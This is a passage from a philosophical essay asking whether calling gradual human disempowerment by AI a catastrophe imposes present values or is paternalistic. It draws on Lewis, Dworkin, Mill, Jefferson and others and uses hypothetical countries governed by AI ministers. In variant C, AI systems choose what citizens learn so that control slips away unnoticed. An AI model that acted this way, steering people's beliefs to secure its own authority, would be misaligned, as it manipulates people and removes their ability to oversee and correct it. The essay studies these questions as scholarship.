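C. S. Lewis had the same worry in *The Abolition of Man*. The book grew out of three lectures at Durham University in February 1943, according to Dósa (*The Abolition Of Man*, 2015). Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* quotes Lewis's central passages at length and argues with them.

Lewis claims that whenever humans gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. He imagines an age in which people master heredity and education so completely that they can make their descendants whatever they please. Everybody born afterwards would be "the patients of that power". They might inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have settled how they would use them. Even within that age, only a small minority, whom Lewis calls the conditioners, would make the decisions.

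Lewis doesn't object to all teaching. He thinks that moral standards exist independently of what anyone wants, and that a father who teaches his son to live by them is bound by them too. He compares this father to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly. A father who instils a belief only because it is useful is, for Lewis, more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

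This is a serious objection to some ways of protecting human control. A generation so worried about disempowerment that it engineered its descendants to love self-government would be acting like Lewis's conditioners. A vote beforehand wouldn't remove the problem because, as Carlsmith notes, even if the whole world took part, the voters would be very few compared with the people affected over the following centuries.

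The objection also applies to variant C. If the AI systems that inform and teach its children choose material because it holds attention or earns money, the children grow up with wishes formed for purposes they know nothing about. There may be no conditioners, since nobody need have planned this. Carlsmith accepts that domination requires agents on both sides, so an unplanned process may wrong people less than a deliberate one. But Lewis also complains that later generations would have less power over what follows, and these children would have less power whether or not anybody intended it.

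Lewis goes too far if he means that shaping people's values always makes them less free. Carlsmith imagines creating Bob, knowing that Bob loves joy and will use a powerful machine to make more of it. Bob still makes the choice himself. Nobody coerces him, and he is no less free than he would be if chance had given him the same character. Very young children don't have settled values to consult, so something has to shape the values they develop.

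For influence on people who already exist, Carlsmith suggests looking at the method used and at whether they consent, understand what they are getting into and can refuse. He is happy for people to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by directly altering his brain. Influence over who comes to exist raises different problems, because nobody is there to consent. He gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. None of the copies would regret this, but Carlsmith thinks it could still amount to tyranny.

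### Is accepting whatever values come neutral?

A person persuaded by Lewis might decide to impose nothing and accept whatever values later people have, but those values depend partly on what we do now. A government that lets AI systems teach its children will produce different adults from one that forbids it, so resolving to respect the adults' values doesn't help a government decide whether to allow it. If values keep drifting, it is also unclear whether to defer to the people of 2200 or those of 2400, who may disagree.

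Carlsmith points out that if you don't try to influence future values, some mixture of blind processes and other people's efforts will determine them. He thinks letting this happen can be wise in many cases, but he sees no reason in principle to prefer it.

Hanson told Grace that we should let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose for ourselves. But by his own account of history, competition and circumstance will mostly decide that for them. He also has a preference about the result. He told Grace he feared a civilisation so afraid of change that it never left its solar system, and he would accept very strange descendants in exchange for one that spread across the galaxies. Many people today would not make that trade, and preferring it is as much a present value as preferring human control.

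His more recent writing makes this clearer. *My Culture Posts*, his own index, lists two posts on the subject from 2018 and more than fifty from October 2023 to February 2025, including one called "I Fear Maladaptive Culture". The essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes his turn from optimism to alarm and quotes him: "I can't stay loyal to my culture". He worries that values may now be changing in ways that make a society less able to survive, not about change itself. In the past many separate cultures competed, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. An interview with Hanson in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) calls today's single world culture a historical anomaly. With fewer rivals, a culture can accumulate harmful customs for a long time. The podcast The Trajectory summarises his forecast as a likely collapse of the present world order, followed by a more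 adaptive successor.

Hanson now wants people to steer culture deliberately, so he no longer recommends accepting whatever comes. He still objects to tying AI to human values, and in September 2026 he published a post called "Don't Other AIs". In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that market competition will produce more adaptive cultures among AI systems, provided that people neither love AI so much that they shield it from the market nor fear it so much that they force it to follow human culture. A reader asked why anyone would want this if the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. The reader also complained that "adaptive" can describe a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI that makes a profit, and that these can conflict.

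The disagreement is between two standards that people hold today. Hanson gives great weight to whether a culture survives and grows, while those who fear disempowerment give more weight to whether humans direct it. A culture could survive for a million years while making its members miserable, so anyone who favours Hanson's standard has to defend it like any other.

### Weighing present and future standards together

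Perhaps the judgment can draw on both generations' standards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a similar compromise for individuals in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). People who choose a career or decide whether to have a child often know that the choice will change what they care about. Pettigrew suggests treating a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group with different opinions. To evaluate a possible life, the person takes a weighted average of how good it is by the standards of the selves who live it. Different people may reasonably choose different weights.

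Suppose we applied this to generations. Present people rate the future with human control at 10 and the future without it at 2, and the later people in each future rate their own at 9. If present people's ratings have weight *w*, and later people's have the remaining 1 − *w*, then:

- keeping control scores 10*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 + *w*
- losing control scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Keeping control wins by 8*w* for any *w* above zero, however small. Later people are equally content in both futures, so their ratings cancel out and only ours affect the result. The critic may find this unfair, but it doesn't require anyone to treat present values as more important than future ones.

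But this result depends on small differences in later people's ratings. If people without control were slightly happier with their world and rated it 9.5, losing control would score higher whenever *w* was below about 6%. Weighting the present generation and each of fifty later ones equally would put *w* at about 2%, which is below that threshold. It is also doubtful that anyone can compare later people's ratings with ours. A population that has learned to expect little may rate a mediocre world at 9.5. If only ratings mattered, AI systems could improve the score by lowering people's expectations, much as Parfit's drug supplier improves a life by creating a craving and satisfying it.

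Pettigrew's method is also easier to justify for one person than for a group that spans generations. Someone who gives up present pleasures for a later career also gets the benefit, and memory and intention link them to their later self. Our remote descendants share no memories with us, and they never agreed to be part of the group.

Even so, the calculation helps show that the charge of imposing values is a good objection to setting *w* at 1, which would leave later people's standards out of the decision. But if *w* were 0, we could not object to any future whose inhabitants rated it highly enough, including one that a dictator had filled with loyal copies of himself.

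## Is the judgment paternalistic?

People can judge someone else's life by their own standards without interfering in it. The charge of paternalism is that those who fear disempowerment would interfere. Whether the charge is fair depends on what they do, and to whom.

### Condemning, preventing and undoing

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions for calling an act paternalistic. The act must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, be done without that person's consent, and be done only because the actor believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. A law that makes a reluctant motorcyclist wear a helmet for his own safety meets all three.

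Calling an unregretted loss of control a catastrophe does not meet the first condition for paternalism. If a philosopher writes today that the contented country is a catastrophe, nobody in that country loses an option.

Acting now to prevent the loss is more complicated. Suppose a parliament passes a law that keeps human officials in charge of the budget, the courts and the schools. People who will be born in 2200 don't yet have wishes that the law could override. But Dworkin means his second condition to cover people who neither consent nor refuse as well, for instance because they don't know what is happening. The unborn can't consent to anything, though, so a decision to allow the handover would also lack their consent.

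The charge therefore depends on whether the law interferes with their liberty. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, and who leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and Dworkin thinks the father has not interfered with the child's liberty. Each generation inherits its institutions in much the same way. When people inherit a parliament instead of AI ministers, nobody has yet stopped them from doing anything. A law they could never repeal would be different, because it would restrict people who by then had wishes of their own.

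A critic might prefer the broader definition in *Internal and External Paternalism*, which also covers acts that are contrary or indifferent to a person's values. But this definition too requires that the act limit the person's liberty or interfere with their decision-making, so someone who expects later people to prefer AI government and disregards that preference is not paternalistic on that basis alone.

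The law also affects people alive today. It overrides the wishes of companies that want to sell AI ministers and citizens who want to rely on them. Dworkin compares banning cigarettes with banning pollution. Both bans restrict manufacturers, but smokers accept the risk and people who breathe factory smoke don't. He calls the cigarette ban impure paternalism because it restricts people other than those it protects. Banning the sale of AI ministers is paternalistic in the same way if the purpose is to protect the citizens who want them, but it is more like the ban on pollution if the purpose is to protect those citizens' grandchildren.

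Forcing control back on contented people is the clearest case of paternalism. In variant C, control slipped away without a vote. A century later, a small group might shut down the systems that write the laws and order everyone to elect a parliament, because it believes self-government will improve their lives. That would meet all of Dworkin's conditions.

Even then, the group could be acting to get its own vote back. It would have to disturb the contented majority to do so, because nobody can regain their share of self-government unless the institutions change for everyone. That may be unfair to the majority, but it isn't paternalism, because the group is acting for itself.

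The conditions also apply to those who run the new arrangement. If the citizens did ask for control back, and the operators of the AI systems refused because they thought people would govern themselves badly, that would be paternalism on a very large scale. Anyone who objects to paternalism should object to it.

### Can a verdict alone be an insult?

Some philosophers think interference isn't central to paternalism. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) builds on two of them, Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong. Shiffrin describes paternalism as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency, because the paternalist substitutes her own judgment for theirs. Quong says the paternalist judges the other person's abilities negatively, though she need not think her own are better. For example, she might doubt a friend's willpower without trusting her own.

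If paternalism is wrong because it involves a low opinion of other people's judgment, the philosopher who condemns the contented country may already have done something wrong. The best support for this view is Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, which argues that a paternalistic act is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, because it expresses the idea that the actor knows better than the other person. Cornell rejects explanations based on coercion or motive. He is discussing actions, laws and policies, but if the message causes the offence, a philosopher's judgment could presumably offend even if no law followed from it.

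Cholbi disagrees. He thinks paternalism is insulting *because* it intrudes on a person's agency, and that some ways of treating people as inferior aren't paternalistic. On his account, the philosopher's verdict could be condescending without being paternalistic. The critic may reasonably reply that condescension towards billions of people is objectionable even if it isn't paternalistic.

Whether the verdict is condescending depends on how she explains people's contentment. She can claim that history could have gone much better without judging anyone's competence. A historian who calls the fall of the western Roman Empire a catastrophe isn't insulting Italians who are happy with how things turned out. But if the citizens of variant A, who voted for AI government with good information and could still reverse it, say that it suits them, and she answers that they have misjudged their own good,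 she expresses the kind of low opinion that Shiffrin and Quong describe. She might be right about these citizens, but she needs an argument to show that they are mistaken.

In variant C she can make the milder claim that the citizens have heard little about the alternative because the systems that govern them also choose much of what they learn. This claim is about their circumstances, and she can add that she would probably think as they do if she had grown up there.

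Whether she is being paternalistic also depends on what she does with her opinion. Cholbi's account explains why rational persuasion isn't paternalistic, even if the persuader thinks the other person is mistaken. Giving people reasons leaves the decision to them. Later generations can't answer her in person, but they can read her argument and reject it.

Consent can also affect whether a limit is paternalistic. Suppose a voter supports limits on what her government may delegate to AI because she expects that she and everyone else would otherwise hand over more than they meant to. She has a low opinion of people's willpower, including her own, but voting for the limits isn't paternalistic towards herself. Those who voted against the limits can still complain of paternalism if the limits exist only for their own good.

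Cholbi also argues that some paternalistic acts are worse than others, depending on which of a person's rational powers they affect. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* explains this with his example of a recovered alcoholic who worries about her adult child. She could censor every mention of alcohol so that drinking never occurs to the child as something to do, make drinking seem less attractive than other things, or make it impossible for the child to get a drink. Cholbi thinks the first is the hardest to justify, because it interferes with the ability to see an end as worth choosing. He thinks the last is the easiest to justify, because it affects only the ability to act on a choice.

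On this ranking, a law that requires human ministers is much less objectionable than a school system designed so that AI government never occurs to anyone. An AI-run school system that left out self-government would be just as bad, if its designers meant well. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* questions whether the ranking always holds. If doctors want to give a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion against her will, hypnotising her so that she never thinks about transfusions isn't obviously worse than hypnotising her so that she can't move. But both are wrong, and people who want to preserve human control have good reason to avoid anything like either.

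### Soft and hard paternalism

Even a clearly paternalistic act may be permissible. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Arneson describes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, opposed criminal laws that prohibit something merely because it harms the person who does it. Feinberg thought the state should leave people free to harm themselves if their choice is voluntary enough. He accepted only soft paternalism, which Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines as the view that paternalism can be justified only if the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. Hard paternalists also allow interference with some fully voluntary choices.

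In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist may keep holding him back.

While people are still losing control in variant C, they are in much the same position as the man at the bridge. Nobody chose the combined result of the separate handovers, and many people may not have foreseen it. A soft paternalist could therefore halt further delegation until the public understood where it was leading and could decide whether to continue. If people then chose the handover, she would have no objection on their behalf.

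Soft paternalism also permits some intervention after the change, but less than those who regret the change on the citizens' behalf may want. A soft paternalist might interrupt the AI systems' control over news and teaching so that the citizens could hear the case for self-government and be asked what they want. She could not impose self-government on them permanently. If they still preferred AI government after a fair hearing, only a hard paternalist could overrule them for their own good.

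In practice it would be very difficult to tell when people who don't regret losing control had heard both sides fairly. Anyone who refuses to count their answer until they ask for control back is a hard paternalist, even if she denies it. The opposite mistake is to accept their first answer when they have heard only one side all their lives.

Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. He imagines someone who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, and someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A *weak* paternalist may restrain only the first, while a *strong* paternalist may restrain both. Citizens who approve of their government because they think human ministers still run it are mistaken about a fact. Telling them the truth would interfere with them very mildly, if at all. Those who know the truth and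 value good administration above self-government can be wrong only about values, so only a strong paternalist has grounds to interfere.

In variants A and B, where the vote was free and well informed, soft paternalism gives no reason to stop the voters for their own sake. In B, where nobody can undo the result, there may still be a reason to stop them for the sake of other people.

### Can people consent afterwards?

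Paternalists often expect their beneficiaries to thank them later. In 1972 Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child would eventually see that they were wise. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed this into a general account based on people's actual consent. Her condition, as quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), is that the person must explicitly consent before or after the interference, or afterwards be disposed to consent on being asked or on learning some relevant fact.

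Appealing to later approval is attractive because it seems to remove the complaint. If you drag a man off the damaged bridge, he may be furious until he sees the missing planks. Once he says he doesn't mind, it's hard to see who else could object on his behalf. By the same reasoning, the contented citizens' approval could excuse those who ended human control. And if humans were still in control in 2200 and were glad they were, their approval could excuse the parliament that prevented the handover.

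However, people can be pleased that something happened without consenting to it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a prankster who throws your bag into a river, when neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad the bag is in the river and still demand payment for your ruined belongings. Chwang holds that consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up one's claim to compensation, and that having no attitude at all doesn't count as not minding. So citizens who have never realised that they lost control have not consented to the loss. At most they would consent if they knew. That would satisfy Carter's condition, but it is hard to establish without telling them.

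A more serious problem arises if the interference itself causes the consent. Suppose a scientist does something terrible to people and then brainwashes them into approving of it. Chwang, who defends subsequent consent, agrees that this approval doesn't excuse the act. He argues that the same would be true if the scientist had brainwashed them into agreeing beforehand. In both cases the consent fails because its cause bypassed their reason, regardless of when they gave it.

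Giving more weight to what victims of brainwashing thought beforehand doesn't help with people who never had an earlier opinion. Chwang's example is children raised in a religious cult, who grow up approving of the restrictions their parents placed on them because their parents also taught them the values by which they judge. But ordinary parents also teach their children the values by which the children later approve of their upbringing, and most of us don't think this is brainwashing. Chwang says the difference must lie in how the consent came about, and admits that he has no full account of which causes are acceptable.

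Those who bring about disempowerment can't rely on the approval of citizens whom their own systems have taught to approve. Those who prevent it have the same problem. If a parliament bans AI ministers and then fills the curriculum with praise of self-government, the pupils' approval is little evidence of whether the ban was justified. Both groups would also have influenced which people exist to judge the outcome, whereas the cult's children would have existed whatever their parents taught them.

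A referendum before the handover would not necessarily avoid the problem. If AI systems persuaded the voters in variant B by methods that bypassed their reason, the vote would be no more valid than the permission produced by brainwashing in the scientist example.

Chwang's view does suggest how either group could make its approval of its own government count for more. The man on the bridge can look at the missing planks and make up his own mind, even though someone else dragged him there. Similarly, schools in a society under human control could present the case for AI government fairly, and citizens of an AI government could hear the best case against it.

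A soft paternalist doesn't need anybody's later approval. In C. L. Ten's discussion of the bridge example, in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the man condemns the person who stopped him. She was still right to stop him, provided she didn't know that he would object, but she would be wrong to do it again. This reasoning is a more secure defence of a temporary halt to delegation than a prediction that later generations will be grateful, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban.

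### Harm to later selves and harm to others

Mill thought that power could rightfully be used against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others, never simply for that adult's own good. His principle requires a clear line between harming oneself and harming others. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* that this line is blurred.

He relies on Parfit's view that a person's survival consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and character traits. These connections can be stronger or weaker, so a person may have little in common with who they will be in fifty years. Parfit concluded that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", so their interests need special protection.

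In one of Wilkinson's cases, John was briefly obsessed in his twenties with a novel about a man who makes decisions by rolling dice. He rolled dice to decide whether doctors should ever resuscitate him, and signed a refusal. At 50, healthy and having long ago lost interest in dice, he collapses at a party. If John's husband had rolled dice at the party to decide whether to call an ambulance, the other guests would rightly have ignored him. Wilkinson asks why the young John should have so much more authority over the 50-year-old John than his husband has. He proposes that we should stop people from doing to a psychologically distant later self whatever we would be justified in stopping them from doing to others, a view he calls identity-relative paternalism.

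In variant B, a woman who votes for an irreversible handover at 25 may want her say back at 80. Wilkinson's principle offers some reason to protect the older woman from the younger one. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* considers and rejects the reply that a person owns her later selves and may do what she likes with them. Even if it worked, that reply would not apply to children, who are not the voters' later selves. A ten-year-old on the day of the referendum has no vote and may live under the result for seventy years. If the handover would harm that child, stopping the voters prevents harm to others in the ordinary sense, and this argument doesn't depend on Parfit's theory of personal identity.

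In *Paternalism, with and without identity*, Saunders objects that Wilkinson's view may not describe permissible paternalism at all. If the earlier and later selves are different individuals, interfering may be permissible but isn't paternalistic. If they are the same individual, interfering is paternalistic, but we can't justify it by saying that they are distinct. Wilkinson had allowed that one could equally well deny that such interference is paternalistic. Saunders's objection helps the defender in the case of the handover, because the voters' children are plainly different individuals from the voters, so protecting the children from them isn't paternalism towards the voters.

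Schantz's objection in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent* is harder to answer. He imagines a dying oboist who is losing the use of her hands and her hearing. A drug would let her go on playing but shorten her life by some months. She may come to wish she had chosen more time with her family if she takes it, or find the extra months joyless without music if she refuses. Either choice might harm a later self with different priorities, so Wilkinson's principle seems to require us to stop her both from taking the drug and from refusing it. One could compare how likely and how serious the harms are, but Schantz thinks it is close to impossible to predict how someone's values will change.

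The same is true of a handover. Keeping human control might also harm the ten-year-old, who could die at 40 in a war or an epidemic that AI ministers would have prevented. We can't choose between the two arrangements by aiming to protect children from harm unless we have some idea which would be worse for them. A defender of human control can't settle the matter by pointing out that children have no vote on a handover, because they have no vote on keeping human control either.

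Wilkinson points out that a later self can complain of being worse off, despite the non-identity problem. People not yet conceived usually can't make that complaint, so a defender who wants to protect them has to rely on Parfit's disputed view that a future can be worse without being worse for anyone. Acting on that view still isn't paternalistic towards the voters, because it isn't done for their own good.

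Preventing harm to others also does not justify every means. Wilkinson discusses Cain, who refuses to donate part of his liver to his dying brother Abel. The risk to Cain would be fairly low, but we would not operate on him by force. Self-government likewise burdens the people who do it, because it takes a great deal of work. Removing an irreversible clause from the referendum in variant B would burden voters very little, since they could still have AI ministers for as long as they wanted them. Making them spend their lives in committees and council chambers so that their grandchildren inherit a working democracy would be a much greater burden.

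## Would keeping humans in control take a choice away from future people?

Suppose a constitution written this century permanently forbids AI government, but the people of 2200 want to be governed by AI. They would be bound by a rule they never agreed to and can't repeal. The critic can object to this even if the rule isn't paternalistic, because the objection applies whether its drafters wanted to protect later people or just preferred parliaments.

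### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson made the classic version of this complaint in September 1789. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he asks whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answers that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he could consume in one lifetime what the land would yield over several, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thinks the same is true of a nation, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

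He then calculates how long a nation's decisions can last. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he estimates that in a society with a constant population, half of the people over 21 at any given time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years. By then, most of the adults living under a decision will have been too young to take part in it. Jefferson concludes that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

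A constitution that bans AI government for ever fails this test, but so does a permanent handover. Jefferson imagines Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoese bankers to "eat, drink, and be merry". France would pay no interest for 19 years, and then more than 12% a year for ever. He thinks the next generation would owe the bankers nothing. The citizens in variant B of the contented country make a similar bargain when they vote for an AI government that nobody can remove. They get the government they want, and later generations have to live under it without having voted for it. Those generations have less recourse than the French, who could at least refuse to pay.

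Jefferson also considers the reply that later people are free so long as they can repeal a law. He denies that this is enough, because representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies and bribery corrupts them. It is easier to let a law lapse than to get it repealed. This matters for variant A, where the citizens can vote their AI government out. That right may be of little use if everyone who would have to organise the dismissal depends on the AI ministers. A Jeffersonian version of A would end AI government every 19 years unless the citizens voted to renew it. To be consistent, it would also make any ban on AI ministers lapse every 19 years unless they renewed it.

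### Madison's reply

James Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that he admired the idea but doubted any country could live by it. A government that had to be re-established at fixed dates would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might be left with no government. If property laws lapsed, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over the new laws.

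Madison also has an objection of principle. The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and whoever benefits from the improvements owes something for them. For example, a nation may borrow to repel an invader, and people born long afterwards still gain from the victory. He therefore thinks one generation may bind another as long as the burdens it passes on don't exceed the benefits.

A supporter of variant B could use this point. If AI ministers have ended war and most disease, the grandchildren have inherited something many of them would value far above a vote. But Madison also liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on "unjust or unnecessary burdens". If AI ministers whom people could dismiss would have achieved the same, making them irremovable was an unnecessary burden. The supporter would therefore have to show that the benefits depended on the ministers being irremovable.

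Madison's other argument is that people tacitly assent to the laws they are born under if they don't object to them. Without some such assumption, he says, majority decisions would not bind anyone who came of age after the founding. The contented citizens of variant B don't object, so by this standard they have assented. But people who can't change their government may see little point in objecting to it.

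### Delegation and permanent surrender

The main answer to the charge is that a generation that keeps control can still delegate. It can appoint AI ministers and let them write every law, and later generations can keep renewing the arrangement for a thousand years. A generation that gives up control for good decides for everyone who comes later. A rule against permanent surrender therefore leaves later people nearly everything the critic says they might want. They can have AI government for as long as they like, but they can't force it on their successors.

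The critic may reply that the successors would be happy with the handover. But making it irrevocable affects who governs only if some later generation would want control back instead of renewing the handover, and then it defeats that generation's wishes. Anyone who objects to the dead ruling the living should find this hard to defend.

People could still have reasonable grounds for wanting a permanent surrender of control. Self-government takes time and causes quarrels, and even keeping the ability to return to it takes work. Some people must keep learning how to run a ministry, and the rest must follow public affairs closely enough to judge whether the AI ministers deserve another term. A frightened majority might also vote out a good government in a bad year. Citizens who understand this may want to settle the question for good and stop thinking about it, and a ban on permanent surrender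 denies them that choice.

Constitutions protect courts and civil rights from passing majorities for a similar reason, but most can still be amended, though with difficulty. The founders of variant B could do the same by requiring, say, two votes ten years apart to take control back. This would guard against panic and still leave later people a way out, provided they kept the skills to use it.

The burdens of self-government also fall unevenly. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, describes the philosopher Richard Arneson's related objection to John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. When everyone is free to run their own life, capable people do well but the least capable may end up even worse off, and Arneson thinks it unfair to make them bear this for the sake of the others' freedom. Likewise, articulate people who enjoy politics may value human control,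 while people with no influence suffer most when human governments fail. A farmer whose house floods because ministers neglected the dams might reasonably prefer competent machines. That is a serious argument for letting her have AI ministers, but a much weaker one for making them irremovable, since she would have no remedy if the machines neglected the dams.

If later generations can repeal a rule against permanent surrender, any one of them could repeal it and then surrender for good. If each of fifty generations had a 2% chance of surrendering, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one did. But if they can't repeal the rule, the people who made it are also trying to bind others who never agreed to it. The defender has to accept either the risk or a small amount of rule by the dead. An unrepealable rule of this kind would be far less restrictive than an unrepealable government,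 because it would leave open every arrangement that people could later reverse. But the critic is right that it would still take away an option that some future people might want.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a person may choose to give up all future choice. In *On Liberty*, Mill approves of the law's refusal to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave, and argues that liberty cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". Mill reasons that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and because a person's choosing something is evidence that it suits him, or that he can at least bear it. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, and his staying with his master is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he isn't allowed to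 leave.

Mill's point about evidence separates the two variants. If the citizens of A keep their AI ministers for a century when they could dismiss them, that is some evidence that the ministers suit them. A century of AI government in B would not be evidence of this, because its citizens could not dismiss their ministers.

Pérez Salazar reports a reading of Mill by the philosopher C. L. Ten that fits the variants even more closely. Ten thinks the trouble with the slavery contract is that it is irrevocable. If the servitude were temporary, or the slave could recover his freedom at intervals, the contract would resemble others that limit what people may do. A man could even serve a master all his life, so long as the law didn't hold him to it. In Pérez Salazar's summary, people have a right to make mistakes but can't give up the possibility of correcting them. By this standard, A is acceptable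 but B is not.

Mill seems to have been stricter. Pérez Salazar quotes an 1871 letter in which Mill discussed Chinese labourers who went to the United States under fixed-term contracts that bound them to particular employers. Mill called such contracts a form of slavery and wanted to make them a criminal offence. If he was right, handing over control for twenty years with no way to end the arrangement sooner would also be objectionable, even though it wouldn't be permanent.

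Not everyone accepts Mill's argument. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, distinguishes freedom, which is the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which is the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for them. If the law refuses to recognise the slavery contract, the man will have more options later, but the law has made this decision for him. *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) goes further, arguing that people can waive the right not to be enslaved, and that the law ought then to permit the sale because of the general presumption in favour of freedom of contract.

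At the other extreme, Ellerman (2024) holds that some rights are inalienable, so an institution that treats a person as a non-person is illegitimate even if the person consents. One example is coverture, an old form of marriage in which a wife's legal identity disappeared into her husband's. He also discusses "pacts of subjection", the collective counterpart of the slavery contract, in which a people submits to a ruler. If a permanent handover is a pact of this kind, even a unanimous vote could not make it legitimate. But it isn't obvious that it is one, because a slave loses far more than the citizens of variant B, who choose their own jobs, spouses and beliefs and lack only a say in the laws.

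Arneson's objection would have considerable force if the founders of B were binding only themselves, but they are also binding their descendants. The arguments for permitting slavery contracts rely on a person's right to dispose of *her own* life, so they would not justify a contract in which she also sold her children and grandchildren. Mill, writing about parents and husbands, similarly denies that anyone is free to do as he likes with other people "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". Respect for the founders' autonomy is a reason to let them live under AI ministers, but a revocable arrangement would also let them do that.

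### Do children have a right to an open future?

Some of the people the founders bind are already alive on the day of the vote. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which protects them from having important choices made for them before they can choose for themselves. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* explains that Feinberg thought children hold some adult rights in trust. A two-month-old baby can't yet walk down a public pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate the right to do so in advance. By the same reasoning, the founders of variant B violate their children's right to take part in government before the children are old enough to use it.

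Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning fails because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and a baby hasn't decided anything. If Amitabh says today that Bailu may borrow his pen, she may borrow it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. The example of the legs is also misleading, because cutting them off violates the baby's present right not to be injured and destroys the whole capacity to walk, not just some of the walks the child might have taken.

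Millum also asks how open the future has to be. A right to the greatest possible range of options is implausible, because almost anything parents do closes off some options. A right to a reasonable range is more plausible, but then we need other considerations to decide which options matter. His later paper, *No right to an open future*, concludes that the child's interests and other, less controversial rights already support whatever is justified in claims to such a right.

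A strong version of this right would also count against defenders of human control, because a child who grows up among elections and parliaments can't also grow up in a country where nobody has ever had to think about politics. Millum's point about capacities is more useful to them. If a government rules out one kind of AI ministry, later people lose one option, but in variant B they lose the collective capacity to choose a form of government, and with it every choice that depended on that capacity. That looks like a more serious loss, though a person who never wanted to use the capacity may not be much worse off without it.

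The standard test case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, shows how much depends on being able to leave. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) describes how the court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. This closed off many careers. But an Amish adult who regrets her upbringing can move to the next town and study, even if she finds it hard, whereas citizens of the contented country have nowhere else to go.

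### The contented dementia patient

A defender of human control might make the bolder claim that our values have authority over later generations, just as a person's earlier values sometimes have authority over her later life, even if she is content by then. If that were true, we would be entitled to insist on self-government whatever later generations thought of it.

The best-known argument for such authority concerns dementia and comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism). His example is Margo, a real patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, recounts that she listened to the same songs again and again and couldn't remember her carers' names, yet Andrew Firlik, who described her case, thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier,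 Margo had signed an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has an illness doctors could easily treat.

Dworkin thinks they should follow the directive. His reason, as *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* explains, is that people have both experiential interests in pleasant experiences and critical interests in leading a life that is meaningful by their own standards. Margo's days are pleasant, but when she could still judge her life as a whole, she decided that it should not end this way.

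The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten the deaths of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* describes her alternative, which is to assess the patient's current interests. A person who cares a great deal about dignity and privacy when she signs a directive may not care about them at all once she has dementia.

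Dworkin's view would not give the present generation authority over the contented citizens, even if we compare ourselves to the younger Margo, who understood what she valued, and them to the older one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he thinks the earlier self has authority only when the person has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, and being unable to make complicated medical decisions isn't enough. The contented citizens are competent adults, and nobody thinks a directive binds a competent patient who understands and rejects it.

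The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska sets a lower standard than Dworkin does. She describes a patient who couldn't find her way to the bathroom but volunteered for research because she believed she should help others. Jaworska thinks a person who can still value things in this way has the authority to set her earlier values aside. The contented citizens can easily do this kind of valuing, so by her standard they have that authority too.

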